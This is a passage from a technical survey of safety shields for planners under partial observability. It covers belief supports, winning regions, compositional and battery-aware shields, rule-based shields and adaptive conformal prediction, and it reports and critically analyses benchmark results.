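- $C_s$ is true if the policy wins from state $s$ and every state it can reach from there;
- $R_s$ is a number, called the rank of state $s$.

(Because of the ranks, the method actually uses an SMT solver, which extends SAT to conditions on numbers.)

The policy must allow at least one action for each observation, and $C_s$ must be false for every unsafe state $s$. If $C_s$ is true and the policy allows action $a$ in $s$, then $C_{s'}$ must be true for every state $s'$ to which $a$ can lead. From every non-goal state $s$ with $C_s$ true, the policy must also allow some action that can lead to a state of lower rank.

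Under the last condition, every such state has a path to the goal that the agent follows with positive probability. If the agent leaves that path, it lands in another state that has one. Because there are finitely many states, the probability of reaching the goal within some fixed number of steps has a positive minimum across them, so the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability one.

These conditions refer to states and do not list supports. From a solution, the program extracts one winning support for each observation $z$, consisting of the states $s$ that produce $z$ and for which $C_s$ is true. By the subset rule, every smaller support inside it is also winning.

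A policy without memory often isn't enough. In one of Junges and colleagues' examples, three cells of a maze look identical. The goal is south of the middle cell, and there are traps south of the outer two. A robot that starts in an outer cell has to go north, then go south when it reaches the middle cell. No policy based only on the latest observation can do both.

The method solves this in two rounds. The first round finds a policy that wins from the corners of the maze. The second finds a policy that wins from the outer cells by going north and then switching to the first policy. In general, the solver looks in each round for a policy that wins from at least one support not yet covered, and the new policy may switch to any earlier one where that one is known to win. The method stops when the solver finds no such policy.

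Junges and colleagues proved that the supports found so far form a productive winning region after every round. Stopping early is therefore safe, and its only drawback is that the shield blocks more actions than necessary. Stopping the direct method early can be unsafe, because it starts with too many supports and some of those remaining may not be winning.

The final region may not be maximal, since some supports may need policies with more memory than shortcuts provide. Adding $m$ memory states to the search would produce the maximal region for large enough $m$, but it would also make the problem $m$ times larger.

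### How large a problem it can handle

In 2020, Junges and colleagues tested the method on one core of a laptop, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The robot had to collect valuable rocks and leave dangerous ones (Rocks), cross a grid without running out of energy (Refuel), escape a faster pursuer (Evade), keep away from patrols (Avoid), catch another agent before it left (Intercept), or get past traps when its own position and step length were uncertain (Obstacle). The table gives one version of each.

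| Problem | States | Supports | Winning supports found | Time until the start was covered | Time until nothing new was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 816 | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 226 s | 753 s |
| Refuel | 302 | $7.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{8}$ | 2 s | 3 s |
| Evade | 8,108 | $4.4 \times 10^{11}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{11}$ | 576 s | 613 s |
| Avoid | 13,021 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 40 s | 745 s |
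| Intercept | 4,705 | $2.7 \times 10^{9}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{4}$ | 2 s | 86 s |
| Obstacle | 65 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{14}$ | under 1 s | 30 s |

On Avoid, the program found a winning policy for the starting position after 40 seconds. Running it for another 12 minutes made the winning region about four million times larger, which gives a shielded agent much more freedom.

Checking the graph of supports directly finished on only three of the 12 versions tested, even with a compressed representation. On a smaller Rocks map it took 400 seconds, compared with 19 for the new method. Junges and colleagues report that their regions matched the maximal ones on these benchmarks, but so few direct checks finished that the evidence for the larger problems is limited.

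### Shields for agents that learn

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applies these shields to agents that learn by trial and error. Such agents try actions partly at random, and without a shield they learn what to avoid only by causing accidents.

The shield needs only a list of possible transitions and observations. According to Carr and colleagues, the list may include transitions that never happen when the shield is used to avoid unsafe states, because extra transitions only make the shield stricter. For reaching the goal, however, the transitions must be exactly right. If the list includes the opening of a door that in reality never opens, the shield may let the agent into a room with no other way out.

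Leaving a real possibility out of the model is worse. If the designer of the bridge model forgets that an inspection can miss a crack, a "sound" report appears to prove that the bridge is sound. The shield then allows crossing, and the robot falls in 0.2% of runs despite a guarantee that it never would.

Carr and colleagues trained agents on the same six kinds of problem. Computing the shields took 2 to 167 seconds. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation in training runs of 5,000 episodes, using the learning algorithm REINFORCE.

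| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents can evidently learn a good deal from a shield, but not enough to be completely safe, so the guarantee holds only if the shield stays on after training.

Shields also sped up learning on most problems. On Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but with one it reached the goal after about 47 steps and so found rewards to learn from. On Evade, the shield raised the share of random runs that reached the goal from about 1% to only 8%. The shield guarantees that the agent will eventually reach the goal, but not within any set time. In very short episodes of Refuel, unshielded agents did better because they risked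 running out of fuel, while shielded ones kept turning back to recharge.

### Building the shield in parts

For larger problems, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part's model also includes the states just outside the part that the robot can enter in one step. It treats these states as final because another part covers what happens there. If a part doesn't contain the goal, its local goals are the exits towards a part that does.

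While the robot is running, every part receives the same history of actions and observations and tracks which of its own states are possible (its local support). Each local shield lists the actions it allows, and the robot may take only those on every list. If the robot may be on either side of a boundary, the shields on both sides restrict its actions. The proof that this keeps the robot out of unsafe states assumes that the local supports together always equal the full support.

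On a 10-by-10 Obstacle grid, computing the shield in parts cut the time from 598 seconds to 55. It also cut the time from 1,510 seconds to 213 on a larger version of Evade, and from 1,861 seconds to 450 on a larger version of Intercept. On the smallest Obstacle grid it was slower, taking 2 seconds instead of 1. For five of the 16 problems, a single shield could not be computed within a limit of about 28 hours, but computing the shield in parts took between 14 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes.

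Measured in states, the gain in the paper's results is smaller than the increase of two orders of magnitude in environment size that it describes. The largest problem whose size is reported and that the new method solved has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that a single shield handled. One version of Evade is probably larger, but the program ran out of time before it could count the states.

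Agents with these shields had no violations either, but they succeeded in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for a single shield. After learning, both succeeded in 95%. One possible cause of the gap is that the lists have too little in common. In the two-bridge example, suppose one part covers the case in which the first bridge is cracked and another the case in which the second is. Each part allows only the bridge that is intact in its case, so the robot is not allowed to cross either bridge and stays safe but never arrives. The designer also has to choose the parts by hand, and this problem is more likely if the robot's possible positions are often split between parts.

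### The bridge under a support-based shield

In the bridge example, neither report removes "cracked" from the support, so the shield blocks crossing before and after an inspection. If the robot could inspect repeatedly, five "sound" reports in a row would reduce the probability of a crack to about one in 2.9 million, but the shield would still never allow crossing.

The robot therefore takes the detour and earns 6, compared with 9.087 under a chance constraint of 0.01. Inspecting first would only lower its return to 5. The size of the winning region does not reflect this loss. Every support the robot can encounter before choosing a route is winning because the detour is always available, but the shield still blocks the most valuable action. If the detour were closed, the starting support would not be winning and no shield could be built.

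A different kind of inspection would change the result completely. Suppose it never misses a crack but still gives a false alarm for one sound bridge in ten. A "sound" report then removes "cracked" from the support, and the robot may cross. Its expected return is

$$-1 + 0.882 \times 10 + 0.118 \times 6 = 8.528$$

with no risk of a fall. Even if the inspection rejected half of all sound bridges, the return would be 6.96, still better than the detour. An inspection that missed one crack in a million and never gave a false alarm would be far more accurate, but it would leave the robot with 6.

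### Where the requirement is useful

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same distinction with two card games in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*. In the first, one card is missing from a deck of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, then has to name the missing card. A card that appears cannot be the missing one, so the player wins with probability one by waiting until 51 different cards have appeared. In the second game, the deck contains one duplicate card, which the player has to name. The player can count how often each card appears, but the most frequent one may not be the duplicate, so success is only limit-sure, as with repeated inspections of the two bridges.

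The difference matters because the agent has to reach a goal. Belly and colleagues proved that if an agent only has to avoid unsafe states, and can do so with probability arbitrarily close to 1, then some policy avoids them with probability 1. For example, the robot in front of two bridges can stay safe by waiting.

The Rocks benchmark suits the almost-sure requirement because the robot can find out for certain whether a rock is dangerous by sampling it from an adjacent cell. The requirement also suits problems with a camera that reliably detects anything within a limited range, or a fuel gauge with a known maximum error. It is a poor fit for sensors with Gaussian noise, because every reading is possible in every state, so no reading removes a state from the belief support.

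*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested a support-based shield with less reliable sensing, using 200 runs per setting. On CartPole, where the robot balances a pole and each observation almost identifies the state, the shield was competitive with the alternatives, which completed 97% to 99% of runs safely. On a version of Obstacle with added observation noise, about 98% to 99% of runs ended with the shield blocking every action. On a version of Refuel that hid whether the tank was empty, there were too many supports for the program to build the shield.

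In TaxiNet, an aircraft must follow a runway's centre line using a neural network that interprets camera images. The problem has only 16 states, but no support was winning, so the shield blocked almost all runs from the first step. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a support-based shield treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001.

Their own shield instead tracks a range of beliefs consistent with the data on sensor errors. At its safest setting, it let the aircraft complete 53% of TaxiNet runs, but 25.5% ended in failure. Its guarantee also weakens with time. If each step is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Improving the sensor would probably help more in TaxiNet than improving the shield.

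A designer could also make the almost-sure requirement achievable by deliberately leaving rare sensor errors out of the model, but the robot would then face the same hidden risk as if the designer had forgotten them. Heck and colleagues note that absolute safety is often out of reach. In those cases, it is more honest to state a risk limit than to claim zero risk based on a model that omits possible errors.

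## Connecting a shield to the planner

A winning region determines which actions are safe, and the planner chooses among them. The planner can apply the shield once per real step, to the actions currently available, or at every step of every simulation. An accurate shield keeps the robot out of unsafe states either way, but where the planner applies it changes the value estimates, and in some tests determined whether the robot reached its goal.

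### At the root or at every simulated step

Sheng and colleagues built both versions into POMCP. One, prior pruning, runs before each search. For every action, the planner runs the particles at the root through the simulator, groups the resulting states by observation and checks whether each group is in the winning region. It removes every action that has a group outside the region, then searches as usual among the rest.

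On-the-fly backtracking applies the check during the search. When a simulation takes action $a$ after history $h$ and produces a new state and an observation $o$, the planner adds the state to the particles at the node $hao$. If the enlarged set is not in the winning region, the planner deletes action $a$ at $h$ and the subtree below it.

In the grid world described earlier, suppose the robot has made its first move east along the top row. Given its noisy sensor reading, it could be on the second or third square, and there is an obstacle on the fifth. Another move east from the third square would overshoot into the obstacle with probability 0.2. Prior pruning removes "east" from the root because the fifth square is among the possible successors. Backtracking removes the action the first time a simulation starts on the third square and overshoots.

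Prior pruning and backtracking lead to different actions in the bridge example. The support-based shield forbids every crossing, but prior pruning removes "cross" only at the root. The search can still choose it after a simulated inspection, where it looks better than the detour. The estimated value of inspecting is therefore $-1 + 9.8 = 8.8$, compared with 6 for the detour, so the robot inspects. When the robot searches again, the shield removes "cross" at the new root and the robot has to take the detour, for a total of 5. Backtracking also removes the crossings inside the tree, which lowers the estimated value of inspecting to 5, so the robot takes the detour immediately and gets 6.

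On a longer task, a planner with prior pruning can repeat this mistake at every step. It heads for a route that the shield will close, finds the route closed, and heads for another.

### Shields built room by room

Much as Carr and colleagues did in 2025, Sheng and colleagues also divide the model and compute shields in parts. Each of the four rooms in their grid is one part. The program starts with the room that contains the flag and works outwards through neighbouring rooms. It recomputes a room's winning region whenever that room gains a new exit to aim for.

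The finished shield accepts a support if at least one room's region contains it, whereas Carr and colleagues' shield allows an action only if every part permits it.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the combined region is a productive winning region, but it can be smaller than the region for the undivided model. In their example, the robot stands just inside the second room, on the fourth square of the top row. A move east could overshoot into an obstacle, and a move south would hit one with probability 0.8. The safe choice is to go west, back into the first room, and try again to overshoot the fourth square and land on the fifth. Each try from the third square works with probability 0.2, so the robot almost surely succeeds eventually.

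This plan goes back and forth between two rooms, and neither room's model contains all of it. The second room's region excludes the fourth square because no safe route from there stays inside the room. The first room's region then excludes the squares to the west, because a move east from them may end on the fourth square. The factored shield therefore rejects the fourth square, which a shield for the whole grid accepts.

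### Results with and without a shield

The 2023 tests used 40,000 simulations per step and 10,000 initial particles, with a one-hour limit for computing a shield. The problems were variants of the Obstacle, Refuel and Rocks benchmarks from the previous section, with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal. The table gives averages over 10 runs. "Root" stands for prior pruning and "tree" for backtracking, and a dash means the shield computation timed out.

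| Problem | States | Unsafe states per run, no shield | Return, no shield | Central shield, root | Central shield, tree | Factored shield, root | Factored shield, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 37 | 1.0 | 978.9 | 929.9 | 968.1 | 921.7 | 968.7 |
| Obstacle | 65 | 2.0 | 972.0 | 977.1 | 980.1 | 962.9 | 979.8 |
| Obstacle | 82 | 1.9 | 974.0 | 944.0 | 962.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuel | 272 | 20.4 | 861.4 | 795.9 | 939.9 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
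| Refuel | 470 | 40.0 | 741.9 | −261.6 | 904.5 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
| Refuel | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199.0 | – | – | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rocks | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001.1 | 492.6 | 1,020.9 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
| Rocks | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013.3 | – | – | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rocks | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | – | – | −119.0 | 540.4 |

Without a shield, POMCP entered unsafe states on all nine problems. The figures count every occurrence, so one run can contribute several. The middle Rocks map had five occurrences in ten runs, so at least half of the runs were safe. The largest Refuel map had 192 occurrences per run, probably because a robot with an empty tank cannot move and so adds to the count at every step. The shielded planners entered no unsafe state in 300 runs.

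Backtracking had a higher return than prior pruning in all 15 comparisons. On the middle Refuel map, prior pruning averaged about −260, so few if any of its runs can have reached the goal. Backtracking, which applied the same central shield throughout the tree, averaged 904.5, well above unshielded POMCP. On the largest Rocks map, however, backtracking's return was only about half that of unshielded POMCP.

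Sheng and colleagues describe shielding's effect on planning time as negligible. That is fair for most of the problems, but the time per step on the largest Obstacle grid rose from 0.13 seconds to as much as 0.32. On Refuel, backtracking made the search faster by removing branches. Central shields timed out on three of the nine problems, while factored shields were ready in time on all nine.

Most hazards in these problems are common, such as an overshoot that happens in one move out of five. A check on 10,000 particles will nearly always find such a hazard, so the clean record is weak evidence about rare hazards.

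### Particles and the exact support

The proofs for these shields are about belief supports, but the planner applies the shields to particles. Because particles can miss an unsafe state, Sheng and colleagues claim safety for prior pruning only if the particle set is large enough. They state no such condition when they claim that the policy is safe with backtracking, although backtracking also checks particles.

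In the bridge example, none of the 100 particles has a cracked bridge in 13% of runs, as calculated earlier. The shield then uses the support {sound}, which is winning, and lets the robot cross. The robot falls in 2% of those runs, or about 0.27% of all runs, although the shield is supposed to allow no risk.

Prior pruning can also miss an obstacle because it relies on random draws from the simulator. Suppose ten particles are on the third square of the grid and the planner simulates one move east from each. The probability that none of them overshoots is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. In that case, the check misses the obstacle even though the particles include the dangerous position.

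A program can solve this by tracking the exact support separately from the particles. It updates the support after each action and observation with the rule given earlier, which uses only set operations. The update requires a list of the possible transitions and observations, which is already needed to compute the winning region. The planner still uses particles to estimate returns, and a poor set of particles can then make the robot's choices worse but not unsafe.

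Exact supports also improve the check inside the tree. With particles, the search detects that crossing after a "sound" report is unsafe only when a simulation draws a cracked bridge, gets a wrong report and crosses. This happens in about one in 500 simulations that inspect the bridge and then cross. With exact supports, the node after a "sound" report includes both the intact and the cracked bridge from its first visit, so the planner never simulates the crossing.

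*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that use software tools and cannot tell whether a timed-out request went through. The rule excludes any action that would add a violation in some state compatible with the evidence, however improbable that state is.

*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) also uses exact supports in POMCP's tree, but to maximise the probability of completing a task when no policy is certain to succeed. If the whole support is not winning but part of it is, the planner's reward is the probability that the belief gives to the winning part. Suppose the detour around the bridge is closed. The support {sound, cracked} is not winning, but {sound} is, so the reward is 0.98. This is a lower bound on the probability of success, because the robot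 can follow the policy that wins from {sound} and will succeed whenever the bridge is sound. Unlike the support, the bound depends on the belief's probabilities and is only as accurate as they are. It also doesn't forbid any action, so the robot would cross.

### A guaranteed minimum return

Keeping exact supports in POMCP's tree predates these shields. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2016) used this technique to guarantee a minimum return. The designer sets a threshold $t$, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose discounted return is at least $t$ on every possible run.

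Their example is a robot that mines ore of an unknown type, which is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.1. Success pays 100, and the discount factor is 1/2. The robot has these options:

- a mining mode for each type, which always works on the right type and ends in disaster on the wrong one;
- a safe mode, which works with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing;
- a sensor that identifies the type for certain but takes one step.

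Using the type 1 mode immediately has the highest expected return, 45, but its worst case is 0. Using the sensor first returns 25 in every run. If the threshold is 5, the best policy tries the safe mode up to twice and then uses the sensor. Its expected return is 37 and its worst case is 6.25.

This policy cannot depend on the belief alone. Failures of the safe mode reveal nothing about the ore, so the belief is the same after one failure as after two, but the robot should try again after one and use the sensor after two. The planner must therefore also track the return it still needs, $\rho$. This starts at $t$ and changes after each reward $r$ by the same kind of recursion as Ho and colleagues' cost budget:

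$$\rho \leftarrow \frac{\rho - r}{\gamma}$$

Let $F(B)$ be the highest return that the robot can guarantee from support $B$. An action is allowed if $r(B,a) + \gamma F(B') \ge \rho$ for every support $B'$ that can follow, where $\rho$ is the return still needed. In the example, $F$ is 25 while the type is unknown, so another try in the safe mode guarantees 12.5. The return still needed is 5 at the start, 10 after one failure and 20 after two. The third try is therefore forbidden, but using the sensor is still allowed because it guarantees 25.

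A program computes $F$ in advance by treating the problem as a game in which an opponent picks each observation:

$$F(B) = \max_a \min_{B'} \big[\, r(B,a) + \gamma F(B') \,\big]$$

If rewards are never negative, the program can set every estimate to zero and apply this equation repeatedly. The estimates approach the true values from below, so stopping early makes the planner more restrictive but not unsafe. This exact form also requires that the agent can observe its rewards.

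The planner, G-POMCP, applies the test whenever it chooses an action, whether in the search tree, in a rollout or in the real world. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that if some policy can guarantee the threshold from the start, every run meets it, however badly the particles represent the belief. On a RockSample map with 10,207 states, the preparation took 184 seconds and each decision took about 0.8 seconds. The average return was about 15.7 for thresholds up to 6 and fell to 11.3 for thresholds above 6.5. In a task where a robot moves through hallways with traps, raising the threshold from 0 to 5,150 lowered the average return from about 7,137 to 6,161.

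Guaranteeing a minimum return does not keep a robot out of unsafe states. If no future reward can be negative, a robot that has already earned its threshold can drive off a cliff without violating the guarantee. Penalties only partly solve this, because discounting shrinks the distant ones. The method suits tasks in which the return itself matters, such as securing a minimum profit, better than tasks with forbidden states. In 2018, Chatterjee and colleagues relaxed the requirement with RAMCP, the planner described earlier, which must meet the threshold only with a stated probability.

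### Shields for a limited battery

For a robot that must not run out of power, safety depends on its battery level as well as its position. Including the battery level in the state would multiply the number of states by the number of levels, so *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) keeps the level separate. In its model, a consumption POMDP, each action uses a whole number of units of energy, and certain states recharge the battery to full capacity. The robot must never run out and must reach its goal with probability one, at the lowest expected cost. It can observe its battery level and whether it is at a charger.

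The shield is a table that stores, for each support $B$ and action $a$, the lowest battery level $\tau(B,a)$ at which the action is allowed. Suppose inspecting the bridge uses 1 unit, crossing uses 2 and the detour uses 5, with no charger on the way. The detour requires 5 units, and inspecting requires 6 because the robot must still be able to take the detour afterwards. Crossing has an infinite threshold because the robot might fall and be unable to reach the goal. With exactly 5 units, the robot has to take the detour without inspecting.

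An earlier algorithm computes these thresholds in polynomial time when the robot can see its state. When the state is hidden, however, a support may have a path to the goal that only some of its states can follow. Ajdarów and colleagues therefore build a new model whose states are pairs $(B,\alpha)$, where $B$ is a support and the token $\alpha$ is a guess at the true state. After each action, the support changes to one that could follow, and the token moves to a possible successor of the guessed state within that support. If there is none, the guess was wrong and the model marks the token as invalid. A valid token therefore traces a path that the robot could take.

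Running the earlier algorithm directly on this model gives wrong answers, because a policy in the model can use the token, which the real robot doesn't have. In one example, the robot may be in either of two states that look the same but require different actions. A policy that knows the token always picks the right action, but the robot has to guess, and a wrong guess may leave it stuck at a charger from which it can never reach the goal.

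Ajdarów and colleagues solve this in three steps:

1. For every pair at a charger, the program checks whether some policy never runs out of power and has at least some chance of reaching the goal.
2. If the answer is no for even one guess, the program stops treating that support as a charger, whatever the token.
3. It repeats the check, since losing one charger can make others useless, until nothing changes.

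In the example, the dead end no longer counts as a charger. A robot stuck there would run out of power in the model, so the shield blocks the actions that could lead there.

It's enough to check that the robot has some chance of reaching the goal, because it can keep trying. At each remaining charger it can guess its state, follow the policy for that guess for a fixed number of steps, then go safely to another charger and guess again. Every round has a fixed minimum chance of success, so the robot reaches the goal with probability one.

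The resulting shield is exact. It allows every policy that meets the whole requirement and blocks any action that could exhaust the battery or make the requirement impossible to meet. Computing it takes time exponential in the number of states, but the time depends on the battery's capacity only through the number of digits in that capacity. The shield could therefore be computed for a street map of Manhattan with 22,434 states and a capacity of 1,000 units. Including the battery level in the state would have given the model over 22 million states.

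Ajdarów and colleagues' planner, FiPOMDP, is POMCP with this shield. Each tree node stores the exact support and the battery level, and the planner chooses only allowed actions in the tree, in the rollouts and in the real world. As the number of simulations grows, the probability that the planner chooses an action that is optimal over a fixed number of steps tends to one.

The tests included a version of Tiger in which listening uses power, and an underwater vehicle that drifts with the current and has a noisy position sensor. In the Manhattan task, an electric car's consumption depends on traffic it can't observe. The table gives results over 1,000 runs for Tiger and 100 for the others. FiPOMDP never ran out of power.

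| Problem | POMCP ran out of power | POMCP reached the goal | FiPOMDP reached the goal | Seconds per decision, POMCP | Seconds per decision, FiPOMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 85% accurate hearing | 0.1% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Tiger, 60% accurate hearing | 13.2% | 48.5% | 57.3% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Underwater, 8×8 | 39% | 60% | 98% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Underwater, 12×12 | 92% | 7% | 92% | 9.5 | 10.5 |
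| Underwater, 16×16 | 96% | 3% | 87% | 18.2 | 22.2 |
| Underwater, 20×20 | 94% | 5% | 87% | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| Manhattan | 1% | 56% | 50% | 13.4 | 13.0 |

On the largest underwater grid, all shielded runs survived, compared with 6% of unshielded runs. Computing that shield took about eight minutes. The gap partly reflects a weak baseline, because plain POMCP received no penalty for running out of power beyond losing the chance to reach the goal, which it may rarely have found anyway with 1,000 simulations per decision. A suitable penalty would probably have narrowed the gap without providing a guarantee.

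In Manhattan, the shield appears to have made the car less likely to reach its goal. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that the unshielded car takes a fast route despite a small risk of emptying the battery. This is plausible, but the difference of six percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about seven. The shielded car's 50% success rate is consistent with the exactness result, which guarantees that the goal stays reachable but not that the car arrives within the test's 1,000 steps.

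FiPOMDP's decision times are long for an online planner. It needed 34 seconds for 1,000 simulations on the largest grid, while Sheng and colleagues' planners ran 40,000 in under two seconds. Most of the 34 seconds isn't due to the shield, since plain POMCP in the same Python program took 29 seconds.

### Rules fitted to past decisions

All of these methods require an explicit list of what can happen. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) starts instead from an expert's rule of thumb and a record of the planner's decisions. In one task, a robot chooses its speed on a path with hidden clutter. The expert writes a template such as "go fast if the probability that this stretch is clear is at least $x$", and may add firm requirements, such as $x \ge 0.9$. A solver then picks the $x$ that agrees with as many recorded decisions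 as possible. The rule doesn't have to match every decision, so it may be sensible even if some of those decisions were mistakes.

Before the search, the shield checks each action at the root. It allows an action if no rule covers it, if the belief satisfies the action's rule, or if the belief is close to one that does. If it allows no action, the robot takes a default action that the designer considers safe.

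Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023), in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, added an explicit limit on risk. At top speed, the robot collides with probability 0.028 on a clear stretch, 0.11 on a lightly cluttered one and 0.25 on a heavily cluttered one. With $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the probabilities of these conditions, the expert can require the thresholds in the rule to satisfy

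$$0.028\,p_0 + 0.11\,p_1 + 0.25\,p_2 < 0.05$$

To test the shields, Mazzi and colleagues gave POMCP bad settings. On ordinary Tiger, lowering the exploration constant from the correct 110 to 40 reduced the average return from 3.70 to −4.17. A shield with a rule fitted to the faulty planner's decisions restored it to 3.70. Tiger is a favourable case because a short rule can fully describe the optimal policy. On the speed task with the correct setting, the shield changed only 7 of 3,500 decisions and raised the return from 24.7 to 26.0. With the worst setting, the return rose from 0.7 to 1.6, which was within the noise.

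POMCP's failure rate in the 2023 tests also depended heavily on its settings. In a task where a robot passes charging stations along a path, unshielded POMCP ran out of power in none of 100 runs with an exploration constant of 60, in 1 with a constant of 20 and in 11 with a constant of 5. With a constant of 5, the shield raised the average return from 30.3 to 42.5.

These shields enforce an expert's rule, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that a run is safe. They also act only at the root and estimate the belief from particles, so they share the weaknesses of prior pruning.

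The tolerance for nearby beliefs loosens the rule further. Mazzi and colleagues measure closeness by the Hellinger distance, which for beliefs $P$ and $Q$ is

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{P_i} - \sqrt{Q_i}\big)^2}$$

and they accept any distance below 0.1. Suppose a rule for the bridge allows crossing when the probability of a crack is at most 0.01. A belief with a crack probability of 0.02 is only 0.03 away from one that satisfies the rule, so the robot may cross without inspecting. The tolerance admits crack probabilities up to about 0.057, almost six times the limit in the rule. A designer who wants a firm limit has to set the tolerance to zero.

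Even without the tolerance, a rule covers only the risks the expert wrote into it. For the charging task, Mazzi and colleagues had to work out by hand the probability of reaching the next station from each battery level. Under the fitted rule, the robot recharges when this probability is below about 0.99. The path has roughly eight stretches between stations, so a robot that took the full 1% risk on each would run out of power in about 8% of runs. Mazzi and colleagues accept small risks deliberately, because many tasks have no risk-free policy, but their method does not add up those risks over a run.

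## Moving hazards and continuous motion

A shield computed in advance works only if hazards stay in place and the number of states is finite. People walking across a robot's path violate the first condition, and a robot that moves smoothly instead of from cell to cell violates the second because it has infinitely many possible positions. Recent planners deal with this by recomputing the shield at every step, filtering the robot's continuous controls, or building a finite model during the search and using it as a guide.

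### Conformal prediction

A prediction of where a pedestrian will go is useful for safety only if it comes with an estimate of how wrong it may be. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that uses past prediction errors to set an error margin for the next prediction, without assuming anything about the shape of the errors' distribution.

Suppose a program has predicted a pedestrian's position nine times, and its errors, sorted by size, were 0.11, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.70 metres. The designer wants a radius that will cover the next error with probability 0.8. If the next error comes from the same process as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It has probability 8/10 of taking one of the first eight places, in which case it is at most 0.46, the eighth-smallest old error. The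 designer can therefore draw a circle of radius 0.46 metres around the next predicted position.

In general, with $k$ past errors and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the radius is the error with rank $\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$. If this rank is larger than $k$, there is too little data and the radius is infinite. A $\delta$ of 0.05 needs at least 19 past errors, and 0.01 needs at least 99.

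The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. A pedestrian who walks and then runs for a bus produces small errors followed by large ones, so a radius based on the earlier errors is too small once the pedestrian starts running.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped this requirement by adjusting the failure probability after every prediction. Let $\delta_t$ be the value used at step $t$, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise. Then

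$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - e_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a learning rate. A miss lowers $\delta_t$, which enlarges the radius, and a hit raises it slightly. ConstrainedZero's adaptive threshold comes from the same rule. For every sequence of errors, however they arise, the share of misses in the first $T$ steps satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;\le\; \delta + \frac{\delta_1 + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

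When $\delta_t$ falls below zero, the radius becomes infinite and a miss is impossible. This keeps $\delta_t$ from ever falling below $-\gamma$. Each miss lowers $\delta_t$ by $\gamma(1-\delta)$ and each hit raises it by only $\gamma\delta$, so there can't be many more misses than the target share allows.

This bounds the long-run frequency of misses, not the probability of a miss at a given step. With $\delta = 0.05$, a radius that repeatedly cycled through 95 steps at infinity and five at zero would satisfy it. The misses could all occur while the robot is in a dense crowd.

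*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods. These bounds control the miss rate itself if the errors are distributed smoothly enough. A newer variant, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), reacts faster to sudden changes but has the same kind of long-run guarantee.

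### A shield rebuilt at every step

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses adaptive radii to shield a robot in a crowd. The robot moves on a grid and knows its own position only to within a block of four cells, but it observes every pedestrian's position exactly. A neural network trained on recorded walks predicts their positions up to three steps ahead.

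The planner computes a radius $C_\tau$ for each number of steps $\tau$ ahead, using a method from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022). The method compares each observed position with the prediction made $\tau$ steps earlier. If the robot must keep a distance $\varepsilon$ from every pedestrian, the planner marks a cell unsafe at step $\tau$ when it lies within $\varepsilon + C_\tau$ of a predicted position. As long as each pedestrian ends up within $C_\tau$ of their predicted position, a robot outside the unsafe cells is at least $\varepsilon$ away from them.

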